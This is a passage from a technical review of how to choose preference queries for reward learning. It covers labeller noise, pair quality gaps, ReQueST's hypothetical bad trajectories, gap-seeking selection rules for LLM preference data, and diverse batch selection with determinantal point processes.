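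Errors of this kind also don't average out. If each labeller has an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If the confident tone cuts each labeller's chance to 40%, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the majority less accurate. The response models in common use assume that people are more likely than not to choose the better option, and a learner that relies on these models will grow more certain of the wrong reward.

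The objection is weaker when a question is hard because the options are nearly equal in value. Choosing wrongly between them matters little, and easy comparisons can settle some hard ones indirectly. DAPPER's robot got to within 0.02 of the target posture although its simulated labeller declined every pair less than 0.3 apart. A labeller who prefers a middling body height to both a very low one and a very high one has already shown roughly where the ideal lies, and a smooth reward model can estimate the rest. This won't work for a single false sentence in an otherwise excellent answer, because the value drops suddenly and comparisons of cruder examples don't show where.

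Instead of avoiding close pairs, the learner can allow more answers. Bıyık and colleagues add "about equal" to the two usual choices, with a parameter $\delta$ for the smallest difference that the person notices:

$$P(1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R_1-R_2)}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(1)\,P(2),$$

where $P(2)$ is the same as $P(1)$ with the two rewards exchanged. Setting $\delta=0$ gives back the Bradley–Terry model. With $\delta=1$ and a reward gap of 1, the person picks the better option half of the time, answers "about equal" 38% of the time and picks the worse option 12% of the time, compared with 27% when there is no third answer.

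In the simulations, the third answer, "about equal", consistently reduced mistakes and sped up learning. It also fixed part of the problem with volume removal, because identical options no longer get the highest possible score. The "about equal" answers were informative because they indicate that the gap between the options is small. When the learner discarded them, it learned more slowly on three of the four tasks. The benefit remained when $\delta$ differed between users and the learner didn't know it.

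However, "about equal" and "I can't tell" should be separate answers, because the first is evidence that two behaviours have similar value and the second is evidence only about the labeller. If people who can't check a medical claim press "equal", the reward model learns that true and false claims are equally good. DAPPER uses one label for both meanings. This does little harm in DAPPER because the reward model isn't trained on those answers, but it would harm a system that trains on ties. With separate answers, the system could send "can't tell" questions to someone better qualified instead of learning to stop asking them.

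Helping the labeller can make a hard question answerable. Kadokawa and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-5 as a labeller on frames from the robot videos. Because such vision models tend to be overconfident and seldom choose "can't decide", they instructed GPT-5 to estimate height and tilt in every frame, run a statistical test, and decline to choose if it found no significant difference. Even with this procedure, the choice of questions mattered a good deal. GPT-5 left 24% of DAPPER's pairs undecided, compared with 47% of the single-policy baseline's. Of the pairs it did decide, it labelled 85% correctly for DAPPER and 62% for the baseline.

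Written instructions are a simpler form of help. Mu and colleagues told their labellers to choose the walker that stood more stably, to consider speed only if stability was equal, and to consider posture only if speed was equal too. An ordered list like this makes many close comparisons quick to judge, but it does so by fixing in advance how much each quality counts, which is part of what the questions were meant to find out.

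## How good the compared behaviours should be

A question can be easy for a labeller to answer even if it compares two behaviours that nobody would want. The obvious remedy is to ask about better behaviour, which can mean raising either the level of a pair or its quality gap. The level is the average quality of the two behaviours, and the quality gap is how much better one is than the other. The pairs below have rewards out of ten.

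| Pair | Rewards | Level | Gap | Chance that the labeller picks the better one | Rule that would choose this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 9 and 8 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.73 | Highest level |
| Both bad | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.73 | Lowest level |
| One of each | 9 and 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.9997 | Widest gap |
| Both middling | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.73 | None of these |

The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same answer probabilities to three of these pairs, because those probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards. Any reason to prefer asking about two good behaviours over two bad ones must therefore come from how the learner will use the answer. If the learner already has roughly accurate estimates of both rewards in the wide-gap pair, the answer is predictable and provides less than 0.005 bits of information. Asking about a wide-gap pair makes sense if the reward estimates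 are still uncertain, or if the labelled pair will also help train another model.

### Behaviour that is optimal for a plausible reward

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a question that compares two bad behaviours. In a driving simulator, a rule based on information gain selected a choice between a car that repeatedly hits another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and starts to reverse. The answer would help show how much a person minds collisions compared with leaving the road, but would reveal little about how that person likes to drive.

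Katz and colleagues instead show trajectories that are each the best possible under some plausible reward. They describe driving by features such as speed, heading and distance from the other car, and a weight vector $w$ gives the importance of each feature. After every answer, they draw many weight vectors from the current belief and choose the two that maximise

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j)+\mu\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert.$$

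The first term favours probable weights, and the second favours weights that differ from each other. An optimiser then finds the best trajectory for each of the two weight vectors, and the person compares the two trajectories.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, weight vectors that are far apart can still have the same best trajectory, so the person sees two identical options. Maximum regret, the rule of Wilde and colleagues, handles this better because it measures how much reward is lost by confusing one weight vector with the other. Second, the formula does not rescale the probabilities to add up to one, so they shrink with every answer. If two weight vectors each predict every answer with probability 0.9, the first term falls from 1 to about 0.00003 after 50 answers. With a fixed $\mu$, the rule would then choose pairs almost entirely by how much their weight vectors differ.

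A trajectory that is optimal for a plausible reward is not necessarily good. At the start, every weight vector is equally plausible, including one that gives weight to little except avoiding the other car, and reversing away may score well under that one. One of the 15 participants in the user study chose backward trajectories so often that the learned behaviour also began by reversing, so the method evidently kept offering them. The compared trajectories should get better as the belief narrows, so the rule gives the least protection from bad options early on, when the agent's own recordings are also at their worst.

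Each participant answered 100 of these questions and then 75 standard test questions. Adding a feature learned by a neural network to the hand-written ones improved predictions for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. The same rule chose everyone's questions, so the study is evidence for the learned feature but not for the rule.

The ARC method (Cui and Niekum, 2018) also samples reward functions from the current belief and shows the person trajectories from policies that are optimal for those reward functions. But the person divides a single trajectory into good and bad stretches rather than just making a choice, so one query labels many steps.

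*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares ARC with two other rules in grid worlds of 64 squares, using trajectories of eight steps. One rule searches for places where the robot's policy might lose the most reward, and the other starts from a random square. ARC learned the most per query and the random rule the least, but ARC was much slower than the risk-based rule because it has to evaluate the many ways a person might divide each trajectory. The random rule followed the policy that was best for the most probable reward, so its trajectories were already good by the learner's estimate. The other two rules therefore probably did better because of which trajectories they picked, not just because they showed competent behaviour.

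### Comparing the strongest candidates

For a language model, finding the best response under each sampled reward would be slow. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, choose from a list instead. For every prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model writes 100 responses, and an ensemble of ten small reward networks scores them. A rule called double Thompson sampling then picks two:

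1. Draw one network at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Draw a network at random again and take the response it scores highest.
3. If both draws give the same response, repeat step 2, up to 30 times. If they still agree, take the second response at random.

Both responses normally have some chance of being the best of the hundred, so the rule compares good responses. Once every network ranks something else above a response, the rule will almost never select it again. PSPL, the method of Agnihotri and colleagues, applies the same principle to whole policies, but it wastes some queries comparing an option with itself, which the redrawing in step 3 avoids.

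Dwaracherla and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with three other rules, each sending 32 queries per round to a simulated labeller. The first, the ordinary approach, used two random samples from the language model. The second, Boltzmann exploration, favoured responses with a high predicted reward but had no measure of uncertainty. The third, infomax, picked the pair on which the networks' predicted answers varied most. Double Thompson sampling performed best, and matched the ordinary approach's result from 30,000 queries with about a tenth as many.

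Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining its estimates for responses that there was already good reason to reject, which is the same problem as with route Z.

Comparing high-scoring responses was also not enough by itself. Boltzmann exploration worked best at settings that made it pick the top-scoring responses nearly every time, but it still fell well short of double Thompson sampling. On one prompt, the simulated labeller preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but both learners at some point favoured the second. The double Thompson sampling learner remained uncertain and eventually switched to the first, while the Boltzmann learner never switched.

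The test used by Dwaracherla and colleagues suited double Thompson sampling. They had Gemini Nano write 100 new responses to each test prompt, took the one that the learned reward model scored highest, and measured how often the simulated labeller preferred it to an ordinary response. A reward model can do well on this test even if it ranks the 50 worst responses in completely the wrong order, but it has to be accurate near the top of the list, where double Thompson sampling concentrates its questions.

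### What bad examples add

A reward model that has seen only good behaviour may not recognise a disaster. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, therefore look for bad behaviour on purpose. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment from random actions and then uses it to invent trajectories, so the agent doesn't have to crash a car to ask about crashing. Each invented trajectory maximises

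$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model and $\lambda$ controls how realistic it must be. The score $J$ takes four forms, and ReQueST uses all of them side by side. The table shows the invented driving in a video game called Car Racing, and what happened when Reddy and colleagues removed one aim at a time.

| Aim | What the car does | Purpose | Effect of removing the aim |
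|---|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Settle disagreements in the ensemble | Worse digit recognition and navigation |
| High predicted reward | Drives along the road and turns | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good | No loss in navigation |
| Low predicted reward | Leaves the road as fast as it can | Supply examples of unsafe states | The largest loss in Car Racing |
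| Novelty | Stands still | Cover behaviour unlike the labelled examples | Worse digit recognition early on, better later |

Asking about behaviour with high predicted reward is useful because the prediction can be wrong. In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. The first demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards past it. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them as neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could exploit it. Later high-reward queries were inside the goal region, and low-reward queries were concentrated inside the trap.

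The agent trained in one corner of the map, where it almost never encountered the trap, and was tested in the opposite corner, right beside the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. When the questions came only from behaviour in the training environment, the agents never completed the test, and 75% of them got caught in the trap. The setup made this contrast almost inevitable. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models from the training corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse.

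The Car Racing result is stronger evidence for using bad examples, because training and testing began from the same situations. ReQueST still did better than the other methods, including random trajectories from the same learned model. Reddy and colleagues attribute its lead over the rules that used real driving mostly to those rules' repetitive questions, which rarely included unsafe states.

These experiments all used simulated users. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used ReQueST with human contractors, who supplied safe demonstrations for the environment model and then feedback for the reward model. The agent, which had to collect objects in a 3D world, behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. This shows that the approach can work with people, but not how much low-reward queries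 contributed.

Invented behaviour does not always have to be realistic. In Car Racing, ReQueST worked best when every trajectory had to be feasible under the learned model, since people would struggle to interpret impossible footage. In the navigation task, however, it had to place the agent directly in regions that no single step could reach. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses no environment. It invents each trajectory by choosing every feature's value at random within a feasible range. Many of the combinations are physically implausible, but it still learns useful weights from preferences over them. Katz and colleagues wanted realistic driving because they were trying to discover features they had not thought of, but when the features are already known, even an impossible combination can show how a person would trade one against another.

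ReQueST asks for labels of "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", so a labeller who sees two crashes can mark both as unsafe. In a pairwise comparison, the same labeller can only choose the milder crash, and the answer doesn't show that both are unacceptable. To learn that from comparisons, the learner has to pair a crash with something better.

### Learning from two weak responses

The better response in a pair may not have to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two responses can improve a language model even when neither is better than what the model could already write. They began with a toy measure of quality, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 5.9 headings per response before training.

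| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 (DPO) | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 (DPO) | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 (DPO) | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model down towards the examples, whereas preference training pushed it far beyond them, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs indicated which way the model should change but not how far. This is encouraging if the preferred response is more accurate, but worrying if it also happens to be longer or more flattering.

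The effect also appeared with ordinary measures of quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model. This training raised the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The changes are small but in the predicted directions.

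A larger experiment used the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers collected responses from strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with responses from a model of 3 billion parameters, each paired with one from a model of 1.5 billion, and assumed that the larger model's response was always better. Training on the original data raised the model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0, while training on the new pairs raised it to 63.4. GPT-4o agreed with the assumed preference 80.5% of the time, and using its labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

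To separate the effect of the gap from that of the level, they then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55, and wider gaps brought no further gain. Gains were also smaller when the better response came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, but once the two models were about equally strong, using stronger responses added little.

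Two datasets made the model worse. They paired responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32-billion and 14-billion models, so both responses in each pair were much better than the trained model could write. During training, the model became less likely to produce either response. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour. Pairs of high-quality responses can therefore do harm if the two are close in quality, at least with DPO.

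They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Measure a model's skill by the cosine similarity between its weights and the true ones. Let a student have a similarity of $\alpha_0=0.8$ and two teachers $\alpha_c=0.3$ and $\alpha_r=0.1$. Imitating either teacher can make the student worse. Training it to prefer the first teacher's answers to the second's moves it along the difference between them, and that difference points towards the truth because 0.3 is larger than 0.1. The student improves if

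$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle s,v\rangle,$$

where $s$ is the student's error, meaning the part of its weights at right angles to the truth, and $v$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. The left side is $0.2\times0.36=0.072$. If the teachers' errors are random, the typical size of the right side is about 0.066 with 100 weights and 0.007 with 10,000. In a large model, the teachers' errors would seldom line up with the student's. Real models trained on similar text may share their errors, though, and then the student could get worse.

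### Rules that look for a gap

Geng and colleagues needed no labeller, so their results concern which pairs to train on, not which questions to ask. *ActiveUltraFeedback* turns the idea into a selection rule. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted each response's reward, with upper and lower bounds. The selection rule picked two responses per prompt, and an AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored each from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The one with the higher average became the preferred response. The ensemble then learned from the new pairs before the next batch of 64 prompts.

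The study introduces two rules for choosing pairs of responses with a large gap in reward. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for every response and takes the best, then draws again and takes the worst. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound. Suppose response A has a predicted reward of 3 ± 0.2, B of −1 ± 0.2 and C of 0 ± 2. The predicted gap is 4 between A and B and only 3 between A and C. DeltaUCB still compares A with C, because C's reward is so uncertain that the gap could be as large as 5.2, compared with 4.4 for A and B.

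The researchers used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter base model with DPO and measured the average gain on four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and scored it on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer the right answers.

| Selection rule | Preferred response's score | Rejected response's score | Gap | Gain after DPO | Reward-model gain |
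|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Random selection | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Pure uncertainty (infomax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Best and worst of all 30, by the judge's scores | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
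| Always Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 after DPO, and below 0.02 for reward models, as noise. By that standard, the two gap-seeking rules are tied after DPO and far ahead of random selection, while double Thompson sampling and pure uncertainty are behind it. With either gap-seeking rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better model than 60,000 random ones. The average score of the chosen pairs doesn't explain these results. Pairs chosen by pure uncertainty averaged 3.41 and those chosen by double reversed Thompson sampling averaged 3.36, yet the gains were 0.016 and 0.127. The preferred responses in those pairs averaged 3.67 and 4.75, which may explain part of the difference in gains.

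The order changes for reward models. Pure uncertainty moves from last place to just above random selection, though the margin of 0.019 counts as noise. The fixed pair of Qwen models scores highest after DPO but by far the lowest as training data for a reward model. When every preferred response comes from one model and every rejected response from another, a reward model can probably get most pairs right by recognising which model wrote each response, which doesn't help it judge responses from any other source.

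The reward-model results for the gap-seeking rules are also less secure than they appear in the table. In a separate test with five random seeds, their average reward-model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run of random selection. DeltaUCB's drop from 0.339 is too large to be explained by chance, given a standard deviation of 0.011. The researchers had used the benchmark scores to tune some of its settings separately for DPO and for reward models, so the repeated runs may have used different settings. Random selection had no such settings to tune. However, DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four sets of prompts in the study, by 0.023 to 0.061, so a modest advantage for reward models seems likely.

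The DPO results held up better, with five-seed averages of 0.114 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, but they depend heavily on the training method. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that also train a model directly on preference pairs.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
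| Random selection | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| Pure uncertainty (infomax) | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |

With SimPO, the best gap-seeking rule led random selection by 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between repeated runs. Random pairs with SimPO also beat every selection rule with DPO, so someone training on random pairs with DPO would have gained more from changing the training method than from changing the questions. However, random selection needed the full set of prompts to catch up.

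Gap-seeking rules also need a pool of models whose responses differ in quality. When the pool held only the 15 largest models, the gain from double reversed Thompson sampling after DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. On-policy sampling could cause a similar problem, since responses from a single model tend to be close in quality. A developer who wanted wide gaps might have to use a weaker model to write the bad responses.

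### Finding the best response and teaching the difference

Double Thompson sampling cut the number of queries by a factor of ten in Dwaracherla and colleagues' study but did worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The two studies used the resulting answers for different purposes. Dwaracherla and colleagues wanted a reward model that could pick the best of 100 responses from a single language model. Comparing the two leading candidates suits that purpose because the answer may change which one wins. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the answers became a dataset for training a new model. Double Thompson sampling again found excellent responses, with an average score of 4.86, but paired them with others that scored 4.58. Such pairs resemble the ones that made Geng and colleagues' model worse.

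The reward models in the second study were also used for a different task. RewardBench 2 tests whether they can recognise many kinds of bad answers, and a dataset of near-perfect responses contains few examples of those.

A third use is online training, in which the language model improves while the labels arrive. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) reports that a method based on Thompson sampling needed fewer labels there than existing methods. Each label can be used to improve the next responses, so it helps to find good responses quickly. The method also changes how the system searches for responses and how it learns from preferences, so the improvement does not come from the selection rule alone.

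A wide-gap pair can be a good training example even if the labeller's answer adds almost no information. If the ensemble is 98% sure that one response is better, the answer carries at most 0.14 bits, and the learner could add the pair to its dataset with its own predicted label. Geng and colleagues did almost exactly this, using model size instead of a labeller to decide which response was better. A useful control for the gap-seeking rules would be to train on the same pairs with the ensemble's predictions in place of the judge's scores. If the results were as good, the labelling money would be better spent on pairs whose order the learner can't predict.

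### What an AI judge leaves untested

Both studies of quality gaps used AI models to measure quality. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scored each response separately, and its fractional scores meant it could always rank a pair, however close. People would often be unsure about the pairs of near-perfect responses that double Thompson sampling chose, and would find pairs with wide gaps easier to judge. The advantage of gap-seeking rules could therefore be larger with human labellers than *ActiveUltraFeedback* found.

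It could also be smaller, because people may disagree with the judge about which gaps are wide. On a set of responses with human ratings, the judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time. Truthfulness made up a quarter of the judge's score, so the judge may have given lower scores to some of the confident but false answers that people tend to prefer.

AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark for general helpfulness, also uses an AI judge, and it accounts for about half of the gap-seeking rules' average gain. Programs can check the answers on two of the other benchmarks, which test mathematics and instruction following. In the five-seed test, double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.057 in mathematics and 0.025 in instruction following, compared with 0.024 and 0.028 in the single run of random selection. The judge's taste can't explain the improvement in mathematics, but double reversed Thompson sampling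 showed no advantage over random selection in instruction following.

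## Avoiding redundant questions in a batch

A rule that scores one question at a time gives similar questions similar scores, whether it measures uncertainty, relevance or quality gap. If the highest-scoring question compares a robot that has fallen forwards with one that is standing, the next may well be the same except that the robot has fallen backwards. This does little harm when the labeller answers the first question before the learner picks the second, because the answer lowers the second question's score. But most systems send questions in batches, so the learner has to choose the fiftieth question without knowing the answer to the first.

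### Different behaviours, one lesson

Query diversity is how little the queries in a batch or sequence repeat one another's information. It depends on the whole set, so a learner can't work it out for each query in advance. *MiniRec* (2026), a method for choosing training data for recommendation systems, therefore measures each candidate's distance to the nearest item already selected and updates it after every choice.

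Variety in the clips or prompts is easier to see than variety in the questions, but it isn't the same thing. Suppose a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a robot's body height and its energy use. If $\phi$ lists these two features for a trajectory, the answer to a comparison of A with B depends on the trajectories only through the difference $\psi=\phi(A)-\phi(B)$. In the table, A is always the same clip of a standing robot, with height 1 and energy use 0.5.

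| Clip B | Height and energy use of B | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Falls forwards | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Falls backwards | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Falls down a flight of stairs | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Crouches to save energy | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4 |

The three falls look different, but each of those comparisons only tests how the labeller values height. The crouch comparison adds a trade-off between height and energy, even though the labeller has already seen one of its two clips three times. An agent can fail in countless ways that people find equally bad, so thousands of bad trajectories may teach the learner very little. This is due to their similarity rather than their poor quality. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, point out that a learner can recover the true reward from suboptimal trajectories alone if the comparisons cover the feature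 space well.

A selection rule can't add variety that the pool lacks. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences in simulated control, that an untrained agent's random movements give a teacher little to distinguish. PEBBLE therefore begins by training the agent, without any labels, to visit as wide a range of states as possible. *PB$^2$* (2025) addresses a later stage of training, reporting that ensembles of reward models produce little variety in behaviour. It instead trains a population of policies to differ from one another while still doing well on the learned reward.

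"Diversity" can also mean a spread in quality. The gap-seeking rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* relied on such a spread among the models in their pool. Even a pool of the 15 smallest models varied enough in quality for the rules to work reasonably well.

### Why separate scores mislead

In the earlier table of ensemble predictions, three members gave pair B probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, for an information gain of 0.35 bits. The separate scores of ten copies of pair B would add up to 3.5 bits. But with three equally likely members, the total uncertainty is only $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, and no set of answers can remove more than that.

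The correct score for a batch is the information gain from all its answers together. Asking pair B twice yields 0.57 bits. Suppose the same three members predict 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 on another question. That question alone scores 0.35 bits, the same as pair B, but asking both yields 0.67 bits in total because they separate the members differently.

Finding the batch with the highest joint score is impractical even for small batches. Biyik and colleagues choose ten questions from 200 candidates, which allows about $2.25\times10^{16}$ batches. Scoring each batch exactly would require averaging over 1,024 possible sets of answers.

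Joint information gain does have a helpful property, which is that its returns diminish. Let $f$ be the joint score, let $S$ be part of a larger batch $T$, and let $q$ be a question in neither. Then

$$f(S\cup\{q\})-f(S)\;\geq\;f(T\cup\{q\})-f(T).$$

A function with this property is submodular. Information gain is submodular if the labeller's answers are independent once the reward is fixed, and adding a question never lowers information gain. Greedy choice builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the one that raises the joint score most. For functions that meet both conditions, a 1978 theorem guarantees that the greedy batch scores at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible batch would. If the best ten questions yield 5 bits, greedy choice finds ten that yield at least 3.1.

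No such guarantee covers the ten questions with the highest separate scores. If they are copies of one question and the labeller never makes mistakes, the ten answers tell the learner no more than one would, which may be a tenth of what the best batch would. Choosing greedily by the joint score still takes a lot of computation. To score the candidates for the tenth question exactly, the learner has to average over 1,024 possible sets of answers for each of the 191 remaining candidates.

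### Spreading a batch over the feature space

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, avoid computing the joint score. Their learner samples 500,000 pairs of trajectories at random, calculates $\psi$ for each, scores the pairs separately and keeps the top 200. It then chooses ten of these, collects the answers, updates its belief about the reward and scores the pool again. They tried four ways of choosing the ten:

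- **Top scores.** Take the ten highest separate scores. Bıyık and Sadigh call this greedy selection, but it isn't the greedy choice that the 63% guarantee covers.
- **Medoids.** Sort the 200 values of $\psi$ into ten clusters with the k-medoids algorithm, and take the medoid of each, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. The better-known k-means algorithm uses the cluster's average instead, and there may be no real pair of trajectories at that point.
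- **Boundary medoids.** Discard every point inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all 200 points. Then cluster the points on its boundary and take the medoids.
- **Successive elimination.** Find the two points closest to each other and drop the one with the lower score. Repeat until ten are left.

Suppose there is a single feature and the learner has to choose two of four questions. Their values of $\psi$ are 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 3.0, and their scores are 0.30, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.20.

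| Method | Values of $\psi$ chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores | 1.1 and 1.5 | They have the two highest scores |
| Medoids | 1.1 and 3.0 | 1.1 is the most central of the three on the left |
| Boundary medoids | 1.0 and 3.0 | They are the two ends of the range |
| Successive elimination | 1.5 and 3.0 | 1.0 loses to 1.1, which then loses to 1.5 |

Neither medoid method uses the scores after the learner has its shortlist. Successive elimination does, so it represents the left-hand group by its best-scoring question.

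Bıyık and Sadigh tested the four methods on an abstract linear system and five simulated control tasks, including driving, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket. On the linear system, with ten runs and a noisy simulated user, successive elimination did best, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and top scores. The first three, which spread out the batch, were all significantly better than top scores. Successive elimination was also best on two of the control tasks, but the four methods were hard to tell apart on the other three.

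They also prove a guarantee for successive elimination and top scores, but it is weak. With batches of $b$ questions, either method removes at least $1-\epsilon$ times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it can ask $b\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions. Guaranteeing 90% of the volume with batches of ten takes 23 times as many questions. The proof assumes that only the best question in each batch teaches the learner anything, so it can't show any benefit from diversity. The guarantee also applies only to volume removal, not to information gain.

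### Determinantal point processes

Successive elimination compares two questions at a time. Biyik and colleagues later replaced it with a score for the whole batch. The score is based on a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items. They also replaced volume removal with information gain.

Every question $i$ has a quality $q_i$, which here is its separate information gain. Every two questions have a similarity

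$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 if their feature differences are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as close. In its basic form, the DPP combines quality and similarity in a matrix with entries $L_{ij}=q_iS_{ij}q_j$. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of $L$ that belongs to its questions. For two questions with similarity $s$,

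$$\det\begin{pmatrix}q_1^2&q_1q_2s\\q_1q_2s&q_2^2\end{pmatrix}=q_1^2q_2^2(1-s^2).$$

Two questions of quality 1 with a similarity of 0.9 give a determinant of $1-0.81=0.19$. Replacing one of them with a question of quality 0.7, whose similarity to the remaining question is 0.2, raises the determinant to $0.49\times0.96$, or about 0.47. The second batch scores higher even though one of its questions is worse on its own. The near-duplicates would score higher only if the weaker question's quality fell below about 0.44.

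Biyik and colleagues can also raise the qualities to a power to give them more weight. If the example used the cube of each quality, the second batch would score only 0.11, and the near-duplicates would score higher. The designer therefore chooses how to balance quality and diversity. In their experiments, Biyik and colleagues used a power of 1 and set $\sigma$ to the typical distance between the two closest of ten random points.

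Finding the batch with the largest determinant is again too hard to do exactly, so the learner adds questions one at a time. It starts with the highest-quality question, then repeatedly adds whichever question gives the largest determinant. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply, because adding a question can lower the determinant. The known guarantee for this greedy method weakens rapidly as the batch grows.

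The comparison covered five simulated tasks: a Fetch robot reaching past an obstacle, driving, tossing, landing a spacecraft and swimming. For each task, Biyik and colleagues drew 100 random reward functions. Each learner asked six batches of ten questions, or nine batches for the spacecraft. They measured learning by the cosine similarity between the true and estimated weights. From best to worst, the overall order was:

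1. the DPP
2. successive elimination
3. simulated annealing, a general search method, applied directly to the joint information gain
4. boundary medoids
5. medoids
6. top scores

The DPP was significantly better than every other method on four tasks, while successive elimination was best on the spacecraft task. Simulated annealing optimized the correct objective but did worse than two approximations, because Biyik and colleagues limited it to the running time of the slowest other batch method. With 100 matched reward functions per task, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the results are stronger evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of the differences between them.

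A DPP never selects the same question twice in one batch, because two identical questions have a similarity of 1 and therefore a determinant of zero, whatever their quality. The simulated users in these tests never made mistakes, so repeating a question would have added no information. With a noisy labeller, a second answer can still be useful. Repeating pair B adds 0.22 bits, which could be more than an unrelated question adds late in training.

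### Similar in what respect?

Each of these methods needs a measure of distance between questions, which determines what counts as a repeat. The learner could compare states, such as a robot's joint angles. This needs no labels, but the three falls are far apart by this measure, so most of the questions in a batch spread evenly over states could be about failures.

Feature differences are a better choice if the reward really is a weighted sum of known features, but plain distance between them still misses some redundant questions. Swapping the two options turns $\psi$ into $-\psi$ without changing the information gained from the answer, yet $\psi$ and $-\psi$ are far apart, so the formula for $S_{ij}$ gives them a low similarity. In a pool of randomly formed pairs, near-mirror images are as common as near-copies, and the DPP as defined penalises only the near-copies. Taking the larger of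 the similarities with and without the swap would catch both, but the designer would then have to check that $L$ still gives valid probabilities.

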